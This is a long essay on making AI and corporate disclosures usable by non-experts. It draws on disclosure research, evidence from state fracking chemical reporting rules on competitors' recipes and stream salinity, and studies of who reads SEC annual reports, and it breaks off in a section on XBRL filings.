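# Designing AI transparency for outsiders who lack the expertise to use it

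## What a reader needs in order to use published information

In the regulation of companies, and now of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means letting outsiders see how an organisation works and what its products do. Organisations usually provide it through disclosure, which means releasing information about their products or conduct, either by choice or because a law requires it. Food companies print nutrition labels, listed companies file accounts, and factories report the toxic chemicals they emit. AI developers publish model cards, which are short structured documents on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. For a major model, they often also publish a system card, which is a longer report on its tests, risks and safeguards.

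Most of the people these documents concern are outsiders, meaning people or groups that a system affects but who neither built it nor have the technical training to assess it, such as a patient whose hospital runs a predictive model, a job applicant scored by software, or a family living beside a gas well. Outsiders can open a published document as freely as any engineer can, but they may not learn anything they can use. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) borrows the accounting scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency. An organisation can be open about all its documents and still not be transparent if nobody outside can process them.

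### From release to response

A good deal has to happen between publication and any result. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, who compared eight American disclosure laws, break the process into six steps and call it the action cycle:

1. A government sets up a disclosure rule.
2. The discloser releases new information.
3. Users notice the information, understand it and weigh it.
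4. Users change what they buy, where they work or whom they put pressure on.
5. The discloser notices the change and works out the reason for it.
6. The discloser alters its product or conduct.

A disclosure policy has effects if it changes what people do, but it is effective only if those changes serve its purpose. Suppose shoppers use nutrition labels to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat. The labels have changed what people buy, but they have done little to reduce heart disease and cancer, which was Congress's purpose in requiring them.

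Most of the trouble with technical documents occurs at step 3. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives three conditions for this step. The information must help users pursue goals they already have. It must fit the way they already make the decision, which means a convenient format at the right time and place. And users must be able to understand it. This last condition is close to legibility, which is how well the intended readers can understand a document and use it for a real task. Legibility has to be measured by testing readers, because a writer's own sense of having been clear is poor evidence.

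Each link has broken somewhere, and the American record supplies the cases.

Sometimes the published information is itself wrong or incomplete, and even a reader who understands it perfectly will be left with errors or gaps. Since 1983, federal rules have required employers to give workers safety sheets on the hazardous chemicals around them. One evaluation of 150 sheets, which Fung and colleagues review, found that only 11% were accurate on all four of health effects, first aid, protective measures and exposure limits.

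People sometimes don't notice published information. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on hospital safety in the early 1990s, and several studies found that few patients knew of or used them. Patients kept asking their doctors, families and friends. Many hospital stays are unplanned, insurance and distance limit the options, and the report cards were not available in doctors' offices, where people choose a hospital.

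Readers who try to understand published information can still misunderstand it. In one study, workers understood about 60% of the content of their chemical safety sheets. Professional readers make mistakes too. When factories began reporting how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, journalists widely treated pounds as a measure of danger and ran headlines about the "worst polluters", though a small quantity of one chemical can be worse than a large quantity of another.

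A reader may also fully understand the information but be unable to act on it. Many workers cannot easily change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different solvent. A 1988 law gives employees 60 days' notice of a large plant closing. The notice is easy to understand, but it creates no new jobs and usually comes too late for a union or a town to change the decision.

The last two steps depend on the discloser. A cereal company that sees sales of a sugary brand fall may blame a rival's advertising. A carmaker that correctly understands its customers' response still needs three or four years to redesign a vehicle that rolls over too easily. Disclosers can also improve the measure without fixing the problem. Some factories cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it or by switching to chemicals they didn't have to report. Some hospital report cards may have made surgeons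 less willing to operate on very ill patients.

Fung and colleagues judged that the system of chemical safety sheets worked better for chemical producers and their industrial customers, who used the sheets to exchange information, than for the employees it was meant to protect. In one survey, 30% of employers said they had switched to safer chemicals because of the system. So some workers who never read the sheets were probably safer because their employers were better informed.

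Several steps in the chain can happen without the general public. Since 1975 American banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending, which now covers race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Hardly any borrowers used these figures to choose a bank, but community groups used them to build cases against particular banks and bargain for more lending. The groups had leverage because regulators could consider a bank's lending record when deciding whether to approve a merger. Home-purchase loans to Black borrowers rose by 94% between 1993 and 2000. It is hard to say how much of that increase was due to disclosure, because interest rates were low, the economy was growing, and most of the increase in minority lending came from lenders not covered by the law that tied mergers to lending records. Still, this is one of the better cases for disclosure, and the people who used the data were organised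 groups and officials.

Organizations may also act before anyone has read what they disclose. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic releases nearly a year before the first figures came out, presumably because they expected bad press.

Fung and colleagues judged three of their eight disclosure systems highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. They based these judgements on other people's studies. They also picked mature systems with strong legal backing, so disclosure laws in general probably succeed less often.

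### What reading costs

The action cycle locates the failures. A second body of work, from accounting, puts a price on them. The processing cost of a disclosure is the time, money and skill a person needs to learn that it exists, obtain it and turn it into a decision. Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2019), in *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes*, divide it into three parts:

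- **Awareness** is the cost of finding out that a piece of information exists. An investor watches the government's database of company filings, or pays a data firm to watch it, or skims an annual report in case there is a relevant footnote.
- **Acquisition** is the cost of getting the information out in usable form. It is low for a simple notice that an executive has sold shares, higher for a figure buried in a footnote, and higher again for something like the tone of a manager's voice on a call.
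- **Integration** is the cost of working out what the information means for the decision at hand. Downloading a company's accounts does not reveal what the company is worth.

The lines between awareness, acquisition and integration costs can blur, but the division is useful because they call for different remedies. Putting documents online in a searchable database lowers awareness and acquisition costs but does little for integration. Much AI transparency policy consists of publishing documents where people can find them, so it addresses the two costs that are easier to reduce. A rejected job applicant who has found the audit of a hiring tool and opened the right table still has to decide whether the numbers have anything to do with her rejection.

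Reading one document also leaves less attention for others, for large institutions as well as individuals. Economists call information "public" if it takes no effort or money to process, and Blankespoor and colleagues conclude that company filings do not meet that definition. People choose to learn from a filing, much as they choose to buy private research, when they expect it to be worthwhile.

Suppose that reading a company's filing properly costs $4,000 in expert time, and that doing so can raise an investor's return by 1% of the sum invested. Reading the filing is then worthwhile only for someone investing more than $400,000.

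| Reader | Sum invested | Gain at 1% | Cost of reading | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fund | $10 million | $100,000 | $4,000 | +$96,000 |
| One saver | $5,000 | $50 | $4,000 | −$3,950 |
| 10,000 savers sharing one reader | $50 million | $500,000 | $4,000 | +$496,000 |

The saver who leaves the filing unopened is being sensible. Hwang, Kim and Laux describe the same reasoning in *Real Effects of Information Processing Costs*, where investors may ignore a disclosure altogether if processing it costs more than they expect to gain from trading. In the example, neither the fund nor the saver had the information before it was published. Publication made the fund $96,000 better off and left the saver where she was, although the law treated them identically.

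Ten thousand savers could fix this by hiring one reader between them. Each would pay 40 cents and gain $50. But once the analysis is out, savers who did not pay can use it too. Each saver does best if the others pay, and if enough of them think this way, nobody hires the reader. Disclosure rules face a similar political problem. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, observe that these rules concentrate costs on a few organisations and spread the benefits over many users, who are rarely organised to defend them.

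The example holds the 1% gain fixed, but in a real market the price moves and the gain shrinks as more people trade on the same reading. That gives the fund a reason to keep its analysis to itself. Outside finance, the gain from reading often does not shrink in this way. If one tenant learns that the water is unsafe, she loses nothing when her neighbour learns it too, so sharing is easier.

Four designs try to change the arithmetic.

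Plainer documents lower the cost of reading, but for the saver to break even, that cost would have to fall from $4,000 to $50, and better prose alone will seldom achieve that. A grade or star rating might, but as Fung and colleagues point out, it gives up accuracy for simplicity and replaces the reader's judgement of what matters with an expert's.

Intermediaries such as journalists, campaign groups, stock analysts and union safety officers read or check technical information on behalf of others, which saves each person the effort of doing it alone. All the documented cases in which chemical safety sheets and training changed what workers did come from unionised workplaces, and more than nine in ten American private-sector workplaces have no union. Intermediaries also have their own aims. For example, an environmental group that wants members has some reason to exaggerate a hazard.

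Under structured access, an organisation lets selected people study or use a system under set conditions instead of releasing it to everyone. How closely they may examine it varies widely. One attraction for the organisation is a lower proprietary cost, which is what it loses when rivals learn from its disclosures. Everyone else, including the general reader, depends on what the selected people are able and willing to report.

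An auditor is an outside body that checks a claim against evidence and reports what it found. The saver can then read the auditor's one-sentence verdict instead of the document, but she has to decide whether to believe it. That depends on who chose the auditor, who paid, and how much the auditor could see.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Some scholars, the best known being the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, think that no redesign will make disclosure to ordinary people work. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they examine laws that require a specialist, such as a lender or a doctor, to give standard information to a layperson facing an unfamiliar choice. They argue that such laws fail regularly and that the failure is built in, because success requires legislators to pick the right facts and define them clearly, disclosers to collect and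 present them honestly, and recipients to read, understand and use them. If, for example, six independent steps each worked four times in five, the whole sequence would work about one time in four.

The Clery Act, which makes some 6,600 American colleges publish annual crime statistics, shows how the long chain from publishing information to using it can go wrong. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, and an expert who audits the reports told a reporter she had never found a campus in full compliance. The reports give totals without rates, so a large college looks worse than a small one. A college that encourages students to report crimes also looks more dangerous than one that does not. When colleges still had to distribute the figures on paper, one official found dormitory bins full of them on delivery day.

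Even a perfect document would face what is called the accumulation problem. An imaginary Chris Consumer illustrates it by conscientiously reading every disclosure he meets in an ordinary day: the warning on the toaster cord, the towing company's terms, 3,350 words of conditions on a sports website, and a two-page form before a flu shot. As far as he can tell, the form doesn't mention his one real worry about the shot, a rumour that a version of it is unsafe. Each disclosure is reasonable on its own, but together they take up his day, and each new one draws attention away from the rest.

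Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that plainer documents solve the problem, because complex choices stay complex and a summary short enough to read leaves out what the choice depends on. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One of the harms is that a disclosure rule lets a legislature appear to act while a better rule goes unwritten. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) therefore want policymakers to ask which problems need a real regulatory response and what kind would help.

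Despite its broad slogans, the argument covers only standard information that a law requires individuals to be given so that they will choose better, and the two authors say outright that they do not deny information can help people. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of their book, is persuaded by the evidence against disclosures meant to inform slow, careful deliberation. But he argues that the main critique does not apply to disclosures aimed at quick, intuitive judgement, though he has other objections to those. He would replace the presumption against disclosure with tests of which disclosures work.

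In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, the Wharton legal scholar Eric Orts offers energy-efficiency labels, fuel-economy figures, greenhouse gas reporting and audited company accounts as counter-examples. He adds that compiling a report can lead a firm to examine itself, whoever reads the result. He gives little outcome data for any of these, so they are more useful as leads for further research than as evidence of what works. The mortgage figures are a stronger counter-example because the groups that received them routinely read lending data and could act on it. If the sceptics are right about individuals, as they mostly seem to be, the usefulness of any technical disclosure depends on who else will read it.

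Disclosure is also the wrong tool for some problems. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) broadly support disclosure, but they think governments should use other policies when there is no agreed way to measure what would be disclosed, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency cannot oversee the system. For mercury in food, they think a ban may work better than a label.

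### Seeing a system without understanding it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, two scholars of technology and society, set out the other sceptical position in 2016, arguing that the ideal of transparency confuses seeing with knowing. As Murray-Rust and colleagues summarise the objection, looking inside a complex system does not amount to understanding it. Transparency also assumes that a system stays the same while it is inspected, but algorithms, data and users keep changing. Looking can also do harm, by exposing people who have little power or by giving viewers false confidence about something too complex for anyone to follow.

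If this is right, even the fund's expert with her $4,000 could not gain knowledge from a large model's source code and weights, however much effort she put into integrating them. The objection is strongest against proposals to open up a model's internals. It is weaker against disclosing results, such as how often a tool was wrong and for whom, because a person can use these without knowing how the tool works.

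A further reply is that people can challenge a decision without understanding how the system made it. Murray-Rust and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Joel Walmsley and give the example of a system that tells a claimant she is ineligible for a benefit because of two facts, one of which she says is wrong in her file. She needs to know those facts and to reach an official with the power to reopen the case, but she doesn't need to understand the model. However, she cannot tell from her own file whether the system wrongly rejects people like her more often than others. Somebody has to examine many cases to find that out, which still requires data and a skilled reader.

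From this material the same authors build a test for AI in public services. Transparency is meaningful, in their terms, when it meets three conditions:

- **It is technically producible.** A precise account of which parameters led a language model to one word is unlikely to be forthcoming. Privacy law, a supplier's trade secrets or a shortage of skilled staff can rule out other disclosures that are possible in principle.
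- **It connects to people's lived experience.** It deals with something that matters to those whom the decisions affect, in a form they can follow.
- **It is actionable.** People can appeal, correct their data, leave the service, embarrass the organisation or help to redesign the system.

The second and third conditions largely restate what Fung and his co-authors found about labels and report cards two decades earlier. The test adds producibility, which is useful for AI because a law can easily require an explanation that nobody knows how to give. The test is a conceptual proposal, and the paper reports no trial of it on a working system.

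What a reader needs depends on who the reader is. An explanation of a diagnostic model can be useful to a clinician, because it uses her vocabulary and bears on a decision she is about to make, but mean little to her patient, who benefits only if the care improves. Many individual citizens find it hard to understand both the procedure for a freedom-of-information request and the records they get back. A committed local group can file the same request, interpret the records together and take them to the council.

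## Fracking chemicals: competitors and local groups read the same records

Starting in 2010, American states required oil and gas companies to report the chemicals they pumped into each well, mainly because people nearby worried about their water. Engineers at competing companies could read the same records. Economists have since measured outcomes for both groups, using gas output for the competitors and the saltiness of local streams for the neighbours.

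### What operators had to report

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid into a well at high pressure until the rock cracks and releases gas or oil. The fluid is mostly water, with sand to hold the cracks open. According to McFeeley (2014), a modern job uses 8 million gallons of water or more and over 4 million pounds of sand or similar grains, and chemicals make up between 0.5% and 2% of the fluid. Even at 1%, a five-million-gallon job uses 50,000 gallons of chemicals. The chemicals help carry the sand, let the pumps run faster, kill bacteria and slow corrosion. The best mix depends on the rock, and an additive that helps in one way can hurt in another, so companies experiment and guard their good recipes.

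Some of the ingredients are toxic, and residents worried that they would leak into streams and wells. A 2005 federal law had exempted most fracking from the drinking-water rules on underground injection, so the states acted instead. By 2015, eighteen states required a form for each well. The form names the operator and gives the well's exact location, its depth and the volume of water. It also lists every ingredient with its registry number (a unique identifier for a chemical), concentration, trade name and supplier.

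Most of these forms are on FracFocus, a website that opened in April 2011. Wiseman's *The Private Role in Public Fracturing Disclosure and Regulation* says that industry and state regulators developed the site amid early threats of federal intervention, and that states later wrote it into their rules.

*Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (Konschnik, Holden and Shasteen, 2013) found that readers of the early FracFocus site had to open one PDF at a time and could not search across forms. A landowner could look up the well next door, but had no practical way to learn that another operator had named a chemical withheld on that well's form. FracFocus staff did not review the forms. The paper cites a check of Texas wells in July 2012 in which 29% of the chemical registry numbers did not exist.

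FracFocus had made it easy to get a single form, but comparing forms was still difficult, so SkyTruth, an environmental group, used software to copy the whole site and released the result as a database. FracFocus began publishing its own machine-readable data in 2015.

### What competitors learned

Pennsylvania is the best place to study competitors because the state collected fracking recipes for over a year before it made companies publish them. Operators had to send their ingredients to the state's environmental department from February 2011 and post them on FracFocus from April 2012.

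In the meantime the records were public but hard to obtain, as the economists Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning by Viewing?*. Paying subscribers could look for scanned copies online, but the state was often 18 months behind on scanning. Anyone else had to find the well's permit number, file a records request with the right regional office and wait three or four weeks for an appointment. The office then allowed about 25 documents a day, and at some offices a fifth of the requested files were missing because other staff had them. The economists obtained the reports through records requests and other means, and their assistants spent about 1,800 hours typing them up, nearly a year's work for one person. Few rivals would have gone to that trouble, so the economists treat recipes found only in the state's files as unseen by them.

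Their sample has 4,862 wells. The recipes for only 267 of these came from the state's reports. The rest came from FracFocus, often long after the job. The method depends on when each recipe went online, which varied widely. The median delay was 113 days for wells fractured before the April 2012 rule and 49 days for later ones.

To compare two wells, Fetter and colleagues first work out how much of each recipe consists of ingredients that the other also contains. Call these shares A and B. The similarity score is then

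AB / (A + B − AB)

which is 0 when the wells have no chemical in common and 1 when they have all of them in common. Suppose the first recipe is 60% chemical P, 30% Q and 10% R, and the second is 50% P, 30% Q and 20% S. They share P and Q, so A is 0.9, B is 0.8, and the score is 0.72 / 0.98, or about 0.73. In Pennsylvania a typical pair of wells drilled by different companies scored a little under 0.5.

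Recipes can grow more alike because companies copy each other or because the whole industry gradually arrives at the same answer. To separate the two, the economists checked, for each pair of recipes, whether the earlier one was online before the later job began. Copying from the forms should make the pair more alike only if the earlier recipe was already online, while general convergence should not depend on when it was posted.

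The result for similarity itself is weak. When the earlier recipe was visible, the recipes of different companies' wells were more alike by only 0.009 to 0.013 on the scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, where the economists also knew which contractor had done the fracturing, recipes were slightly less alike when the earlier one was visible. Sharing a contractor raised similarity by about 0.10, so much more of the resemblance probably comes from contractors carrying recipes from client to client than from FracFocus.

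The evidence on output is better. Fetter and colleagues scored each new well on how closely it resembled other companies' recent wells, giving more weight to the more productive companies. They calculated this score separately for recipes that were already visible and those that were not. They estimate that doubling the visible score (strictly, one plus the score) is associated with 7.6% more gas per foot of well in the first six months, though compounding their estimate exactly gives closer to 5%. A higher score for the recipes that were not visible was not associated with any measurable gain. That difference would not appear if the industry were merely converging on similar recipes.

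For example, the model predicts that an otherwise average well run by the company Hunt in the north-east of the state will produce 403 thousand cubic feet of gas per foot if the well's visible score is at the 25th percentile, and 520 thousand, or 29% more, if it is at the 75th. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in fluid volume adds about 16%. The estimated benefit of copying falls to 4.6%, but does not disappear, when the economists control for how much gas lies under each well.

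A referee found this puzzling because rock responds to the fluid that goes into it whether or not the recipe is on a website, so an accidental match should work as well as a deliberate one. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) address this in a later, unfinished draft of the same paper. They report that copying was associated with higher productivity only when the recipe was visible and the copied well was in the same part of the state. The form gives a well's location, from which an engineer can tell what kind of shale the recipe suited. She can then adjust other choices that the data do not record. This explanation is plausible, though they state explicitly that they "do not claim a causal interpretation" of the productivity result.

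Companies have less reason to pay to find a good recipe if competitors can copy it. Fetter and colleagues classed a well as experimental when its recipe was far from every cluster of recipes among the 1,000 most recent wells. Keeping that number fixed stops measured novelty from falling automatically as wells accumulate. Experimental wells fell from 6.6% of all wells before the public disclosure rule to 3.8% after it. Among the most productive quarter of companies, whose experiments others now copied most, the share fell from 10.3% to 3.5%.

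I would not lean hard on that last pair of numbers.

The 10.3% comes from only 11 experiments over seven months, and in the second most productive quarter of companies the share rose from 2% to 3%. The study also has no comparison state for Pennsylvania, and a maturing industry might experiment less anyway. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), a digest of the paper's first version, gives the fall among top companies as 15% to 5.7%, so both versions show a drop, but of different sizes.

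Companies had warned that the rules would expose valuable secrets, and on this evidence they were at least partly right. Disclosure can also harm companies when rivals read their accounts or, AI developers argue, when rivals read about a model's training. Under the fracking rules, good recipes spread faster, but fewer companies looked for better ones. Fetter and colleagues do not estimate the net effect on society's welfare, and they leave out any benefit to the neighbours.

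### What happened to the water

In *Internalizing Externalities* (2025), Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon looked for that benefit in rivers and streams. They combined records of 154,324 fracked wells in 16 states with 325,351 water measurements taken in 2,209 watersheds between 2006 and 2019. A watershed, an area that drains to a common point, averages about 230 square miles in America.

The study tracked bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, four salts that are abundant in the water that rises from deep rock after a well is fractured. They don't break down, so they are a good sign that wastewater has escaped. The laws made companies report the chemicals they put into the ground, which these salts don't measure. Any effect on salt levels therefore had to come from operators taking more care in general.

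The states' rules took effect at different times, from Wyoming in August 2010 to Kentucky in March 2015. For each rule, Bonetti and colleagues compared watersheds that already had fracking with nearby watersheds that had none, measuring the change in both over the same months. If salt fell by 20% in the first group and by 10% in the second, they would attribute roughly 10 percentage points of the drop to the rule. This removes the effect of anything that changes both groups alike, such as a wet spring or salt on winter roads. They also compared each monitoring station only with itself over time, so that naturally saltier streams would not distort the results.

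After the rules came in, salt concentrations in the fracking watersheds fell by 14% relative to others in the same state, and by 9% relative to closer neighbours in the same river sub-basin. Chloride and barium account for most of the decline. The result for bromide was not statistically significant. Some of the comparison watersheds lie downstream and may have received pollution from the wells, which would hide part of the improvement. Leaving out these downstream watersheds raised the estimate to around 17%.

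Several other explanations could produce the same pattern, and the authors tested the obvious ones:

- **A general clean-up.** Phosphorus, faecal bacteria and dissolved oxygen, which reflect farming and housing more than fracking, showed no consistent change.
- **Changes across the whole oil and gas industry.** Watersheds with only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover, showed no significant fall in salt.
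- **Other new laws.** Controlling for new rules on wastewater and drilling barely altered the estimates.
- **States acting because of a local scare.** Neither public pressure nor politics nor the amount of drilling predicted which states moved first.
- **Copied recipes.** The water improved about as much where recipes had changed little as where they had changed a lot.

The timing also supports the paper's interpretation. Salt levels near a new well usually spike 91 to 180 days after drilling starts, when large volumes of wastewater reach the surface. After the rules took effect, that spike was 22% smaller. In the four states with usable spill records, the chance that a watershed had an incident in a given month fell by about six percentage points. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but by the paper's estimate, more than 90% of the improvement came from cleaner operation.

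This is strong evidence by the standards of disclosure research, where most studies have no measurements from before the law. But it doesn't come from a randomised trial, and a state could have tightened its inspections at the same time without changing any written rule.

### Newspapers and local groups

Few residents are likely to have read through lists of registry numbers. Lonnquist and Gallagher (2021), in *Use of Fracking Information Disclosure Policies to Reduce Uncertainty*, found that people in the communities they studied still felt they lacked complete and understandable information about the risks. If the forms changed what operators did, it was probably because people other than residents read them.

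Bonetti and colleagues collected examples of groups publicising fracking chemicals. In May 2012 SkyTruth wrote an article based on the form for one well in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. The form listed chemicals as about half a per cent of the fluid. SkyTruth worked out that this meant 133 tons of chemicals arriving by truck, and added that the nearest house was about 300 feet away. SkyTruth had done the integration step described in the previous section once, for everybody in the neighbourhood. A watershed association in West Virginia posted a list of common fracking chemicals on Facebook, with a warning about their effects on people and wildlife.

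After the rules took effect, local newspapers published roughly 10% more articles about fracking's environmental impact, and local anti-fracking and watershed groups had roughly 6% more volunteers. The chance of a protest in a given county and month also rose by about three percentage points. This timing counts against the idea that rising protest had caused both the laws and the cleaner water.

Bonetti and colleagues then asked where the water had improved most. The table shows their estimates, converted to percentage falls in salt. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of place did not truly differ.

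| Comparison | Fall where true | Fall where not | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local newspaper existed before the rule | 17% | 9% | 0.10 |
| A local environmental group existed before the rule | 13% | 9% | 0.09 |
| Local coverage of fracking increased afterwards | 20% | 6% | 0.01 |
| Volunteer numbers increased afterwards | 30% | 9% | 0.01 |
| More of the wells belonged to listed companies | 13% | 6% | 0.01 |
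| The state set a shorter filing deadline | 14% | 2% | 0.04 |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence on whether intermediaries make disclosure work, but they are also the least certain statistically. Researchers often want a probability below 0.05. The next two rows look firmer, but they sort places by what happened after the law. A bad spill, for instance, could both bring reporters and volunteers to a county and frighten operators into being careful.

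Newspapers and environmental groups are not spread across counties at random. A county with its own paper may also have more people, more lawyers, better-staffed local government or residents who know whom to contact. Any of these could make an operator respond more strongly to a disclosure rule, even if no journalist read the disclosures. Comparing each station with itself removes fixed differences in saltiness, but not differences in how places react to a new law. Wealth may matter too. In the paper's data, press coverage rose after the rules by about 16% in richer counties and by a statistically insignificant 3% in poorer ones.

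Salt also fell by about 9% in places with no local newspaper, and by about the same in places with no local group. Newspapers and campaigners from elsewhere may have covered those areas, or operators may have cleaned up because they expected attention, as factories did before the first toxic-release figures came out. A better test would follow counties whose newspaper closed for reasons unrelated to fracking, or give some groups money and training to use the forms and compare them with groups that got neither.

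On balance, the most likely explanation is that intermediaries, namely newspapers and local groups, were the reason the disclosure rules reduced pollution. The spills, the timing and the growth in local campaigning all support this, but the evidence that the rules reduced pollution is considerably stronger than the evidence for why they did.

### Trade secrets and missing data

Every state with a disclosure rule lets operators withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret, though they must usually still report how much they used. Konschnik and colleagues found in 2013 that operators decided for themselves what counted as secret on FracFocus. They did not have to justify the claim, no agency checked it, and the public could not challenge it through the site. The same product could therefore have its ingredients named on one form and hidden on another.

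Making the rules compulsory did not fix this. Konschnik and Archana Dayalu later reviewed more than 96,000 forms containing nearly two million ingredient records. Companies seemed to have disclosed more when taking part was voluntary, although the researchers had expected legal requirements to produce more complete forms (Harvard Law School, *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds*). *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) documents further growth in secrecy claims. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, told Inside Climate News that it supports full disclosure of added ingredients, with protection for intellectual property (*‘Halliburton Loophole’ Allows Fracking Companies to Avoid Chemical Regulation*).

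*Deregulatory Disclosure Regimes and Masked Absences in Fracking Chemical Data* (2025) attributes the increase in disclosure to vocal opposition to fracking. The phrase "masked absences" in its title fits a hazard in these records. A form with thirty lines looks complete, and a reader without training cannot tell that the important line is the one marked "proprietary", or that a registry number matches no known chemical. Someone who adds up thousands of forms can get a total that looks exact but is too low.

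The gaps affect the two main studies differently. Fetter and colleagues could compare only the ingredients that companies named with valid numbers, so their similarity scores leave out whatever the companies most wanted to hide. Bonetti and colleagues took their water measurements from monitoring stations, so the measurements do not depend on companies filling in the forms honestly.

A missing chemical name matters most to neighbours in an emergency. *An Environmental FOIA* describes a massive fire at an Ohio well, where a trade-secret claim by the oilfield company Halliburton prevailed over the public's interest in knowing what the chemicals were. The article argues that the state could not properly assess the danger to people nearby without the names.

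Fetter and colleagues point out that reporting only to a competent regulator would bring many of the benefits of public disclosure while protecting companies' recipes. Pennsylvania tried something close to that in 2011, and its regulator fell 18 months behind with the paperwork. A compromise would be to publish the location, the operator and the hazardous ingredients promptly, but give the exact proportions only to regulators, doctors and fire crews, since competitors need the proportions far more than a newspaper does. Bonetti and colleagues offer slight support for this. They found that salt fell by 12% in states that made secrecy claims harder and by 6% in the others, but that gap could easily be chance. Filing deadlines made a clearer difference, perhaps because anyone who wants to monitor the stream needs the form before the wastewater comes up.

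## Company filings: professional investors, small investors and rivals

The fracking researchers had to use copied recipes and newspaper articles to infer who read the forms. It is easier to study who reads company accounts in the United States, because the regulator logs requests for them.

Publicly traded companies must file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The report contains the year's accounts, the managers' discussion of the results, a list of risks and many pages of footnotes. Companies file it through EDGAR, a free website that the SEC introduced in stages between 1993 and 1996. The SEC makes each report public immediately, so small investors can open it at the same time as hedge funds.

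### Who opens an annual report

The EDGAR log shows the filing, the time and a partly masked internet address for each request. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, used the logs for 2003 to 2012 to count requests for newly filed 10-Ks. The average listed company's report drew 28.4 requests from investors on the day of filing and the day after. The median company's report drew nine on the filing day. General Electric has a great many individual shareholders, but its finance chief said that people had downloaded its 2013 report from its own website only 800 times in a year, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018).

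Loughran and McDonald conclude that investors generally are not doing fundamental research, or working out what a company is worth from its accounts. The logs don't fully support that conclusion, because they cover only one website. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, point out that investors also get company information from firms' own sites, Yahoo Finance and the data vendor Bloomberg. A vendor can download a report once and pass its figures to thousands of subscribers. The logs are also incomplete. According to the SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), some files are lost or damaged, and the logs for July 2017 to May 2020 no longer exist.

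However, vendors often force a company's accounts into standard categories, and a subscriber who sees only those misses the footnotes and the managers' explanations. So the count is a fair guide to how few people open the full document, but not to how many use information taken from it.

People who open filings vary widely in how much they read. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, tracked all traffic on EDGAR from 2008 to 2011. The average user visited only a few times a quarter, while a small group used it almost daily and opened many filings. This fits the earlier example, in which reading filings was worthwhile for the fund but not for the saver.

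### Does clearer writing help small investors?

In 1998 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to write key parts of a prospectus, the document that offers new securities for sale, in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. The rule did not cover the 10-K, the annual report companies file with the SEC, although the SEC hoped the habit would spread. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) reports that the average 10-K was about six times as long in 2014 as in 1995. New reporting requirements account for much of the growth, so regulation was making annual reports longer while the SEC was trying to make company documents easier to read.

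*The Effects of Reporting Complexity on Small and Large Investor Trading* (Miller, 2009) found less trading around longer, harder-to-read filings, and the drop seemed to come from small investors. This may not have hurt them, because individuals who pick their own shares tend to do worse than the market, and a report that puts them off trading may save them money. Researchers in such studies also often have to guess who is trading from the size of the trade, which is unreliable because large funds split their orders into small pieces.

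*Individual investors and financial disclosure* (Lawrence, 2013) has better data on individuals because it uses detailed investor records. On average, these investors put more money into companies with clear, concise disclosures, and they earned higher returns where the disclosures were clearer. The preference was weaker among people who knew more about finance, which suggests that clarity matters most to readers with the least training. Lawrence interprets the results as evidence that better writing reduces individuals' disadvantage, particularly for those who buy shares and keep them.

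Companies choose how clearly to write their reports, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of readability on investors. Firms with poor earnings tend to write reports that are harder to read, perhaps because bad news takes more explaining or because managers want to obscure it. An investor who favours readable reports may therefore pick healthier companies even if she learns nothing from the text. A better test would give some investors a clear version of a report and others an unclear version of the same report.

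The Associated Press, a news agency, came close to testing simpler delivery when it began publishing automatically written articles on companies' earnings. These were of little use to large funds, which already had the numbers, but they saved individuals the trouble of finding them. In their review of processing costs, Blankespoor and colleagues report that the articles led individuals to trade more, but that this trading was uninformed and prices did not respond any better to the earnings news. Many small investors ignored the gap between actual and forecast profits even when an article included it, and traded on recent price patterns instead. The obstacle for these readers was integration, the step of turning a fact they had been given into a decision.

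### Machine-readable accounts

The SEC next tried to help small investors through software. From 2009 it required companies to file their accounts in XBRL, a format that gives each figure a computer-readable tag. A program can then collect, say, the revenue of 3,000 companies without anyone copying numbers from tables. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016) describes how the SEC phased the rule in by size. The largest companies, with at least $5 billion of shares in public hands, had to comply first, followed by other large companies in 2010 and smaller ones in 2011.

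The SEC argued that making filings easier to search would narrow the gap between small and large investors. Blankespoor, Miller and White tested this in *Initial evidence on the market impact of the XBRL mandate* by looking at the bid-ask spread, the difference between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a share. Suppose a dealer normally buys at $19.99 and sells at $20.01. If she suspects some customers understand a new report better than she does, she may protect herself by quoting $19.97 and $20.03. Every customer then pays more to trade, including those with no special knowledge.

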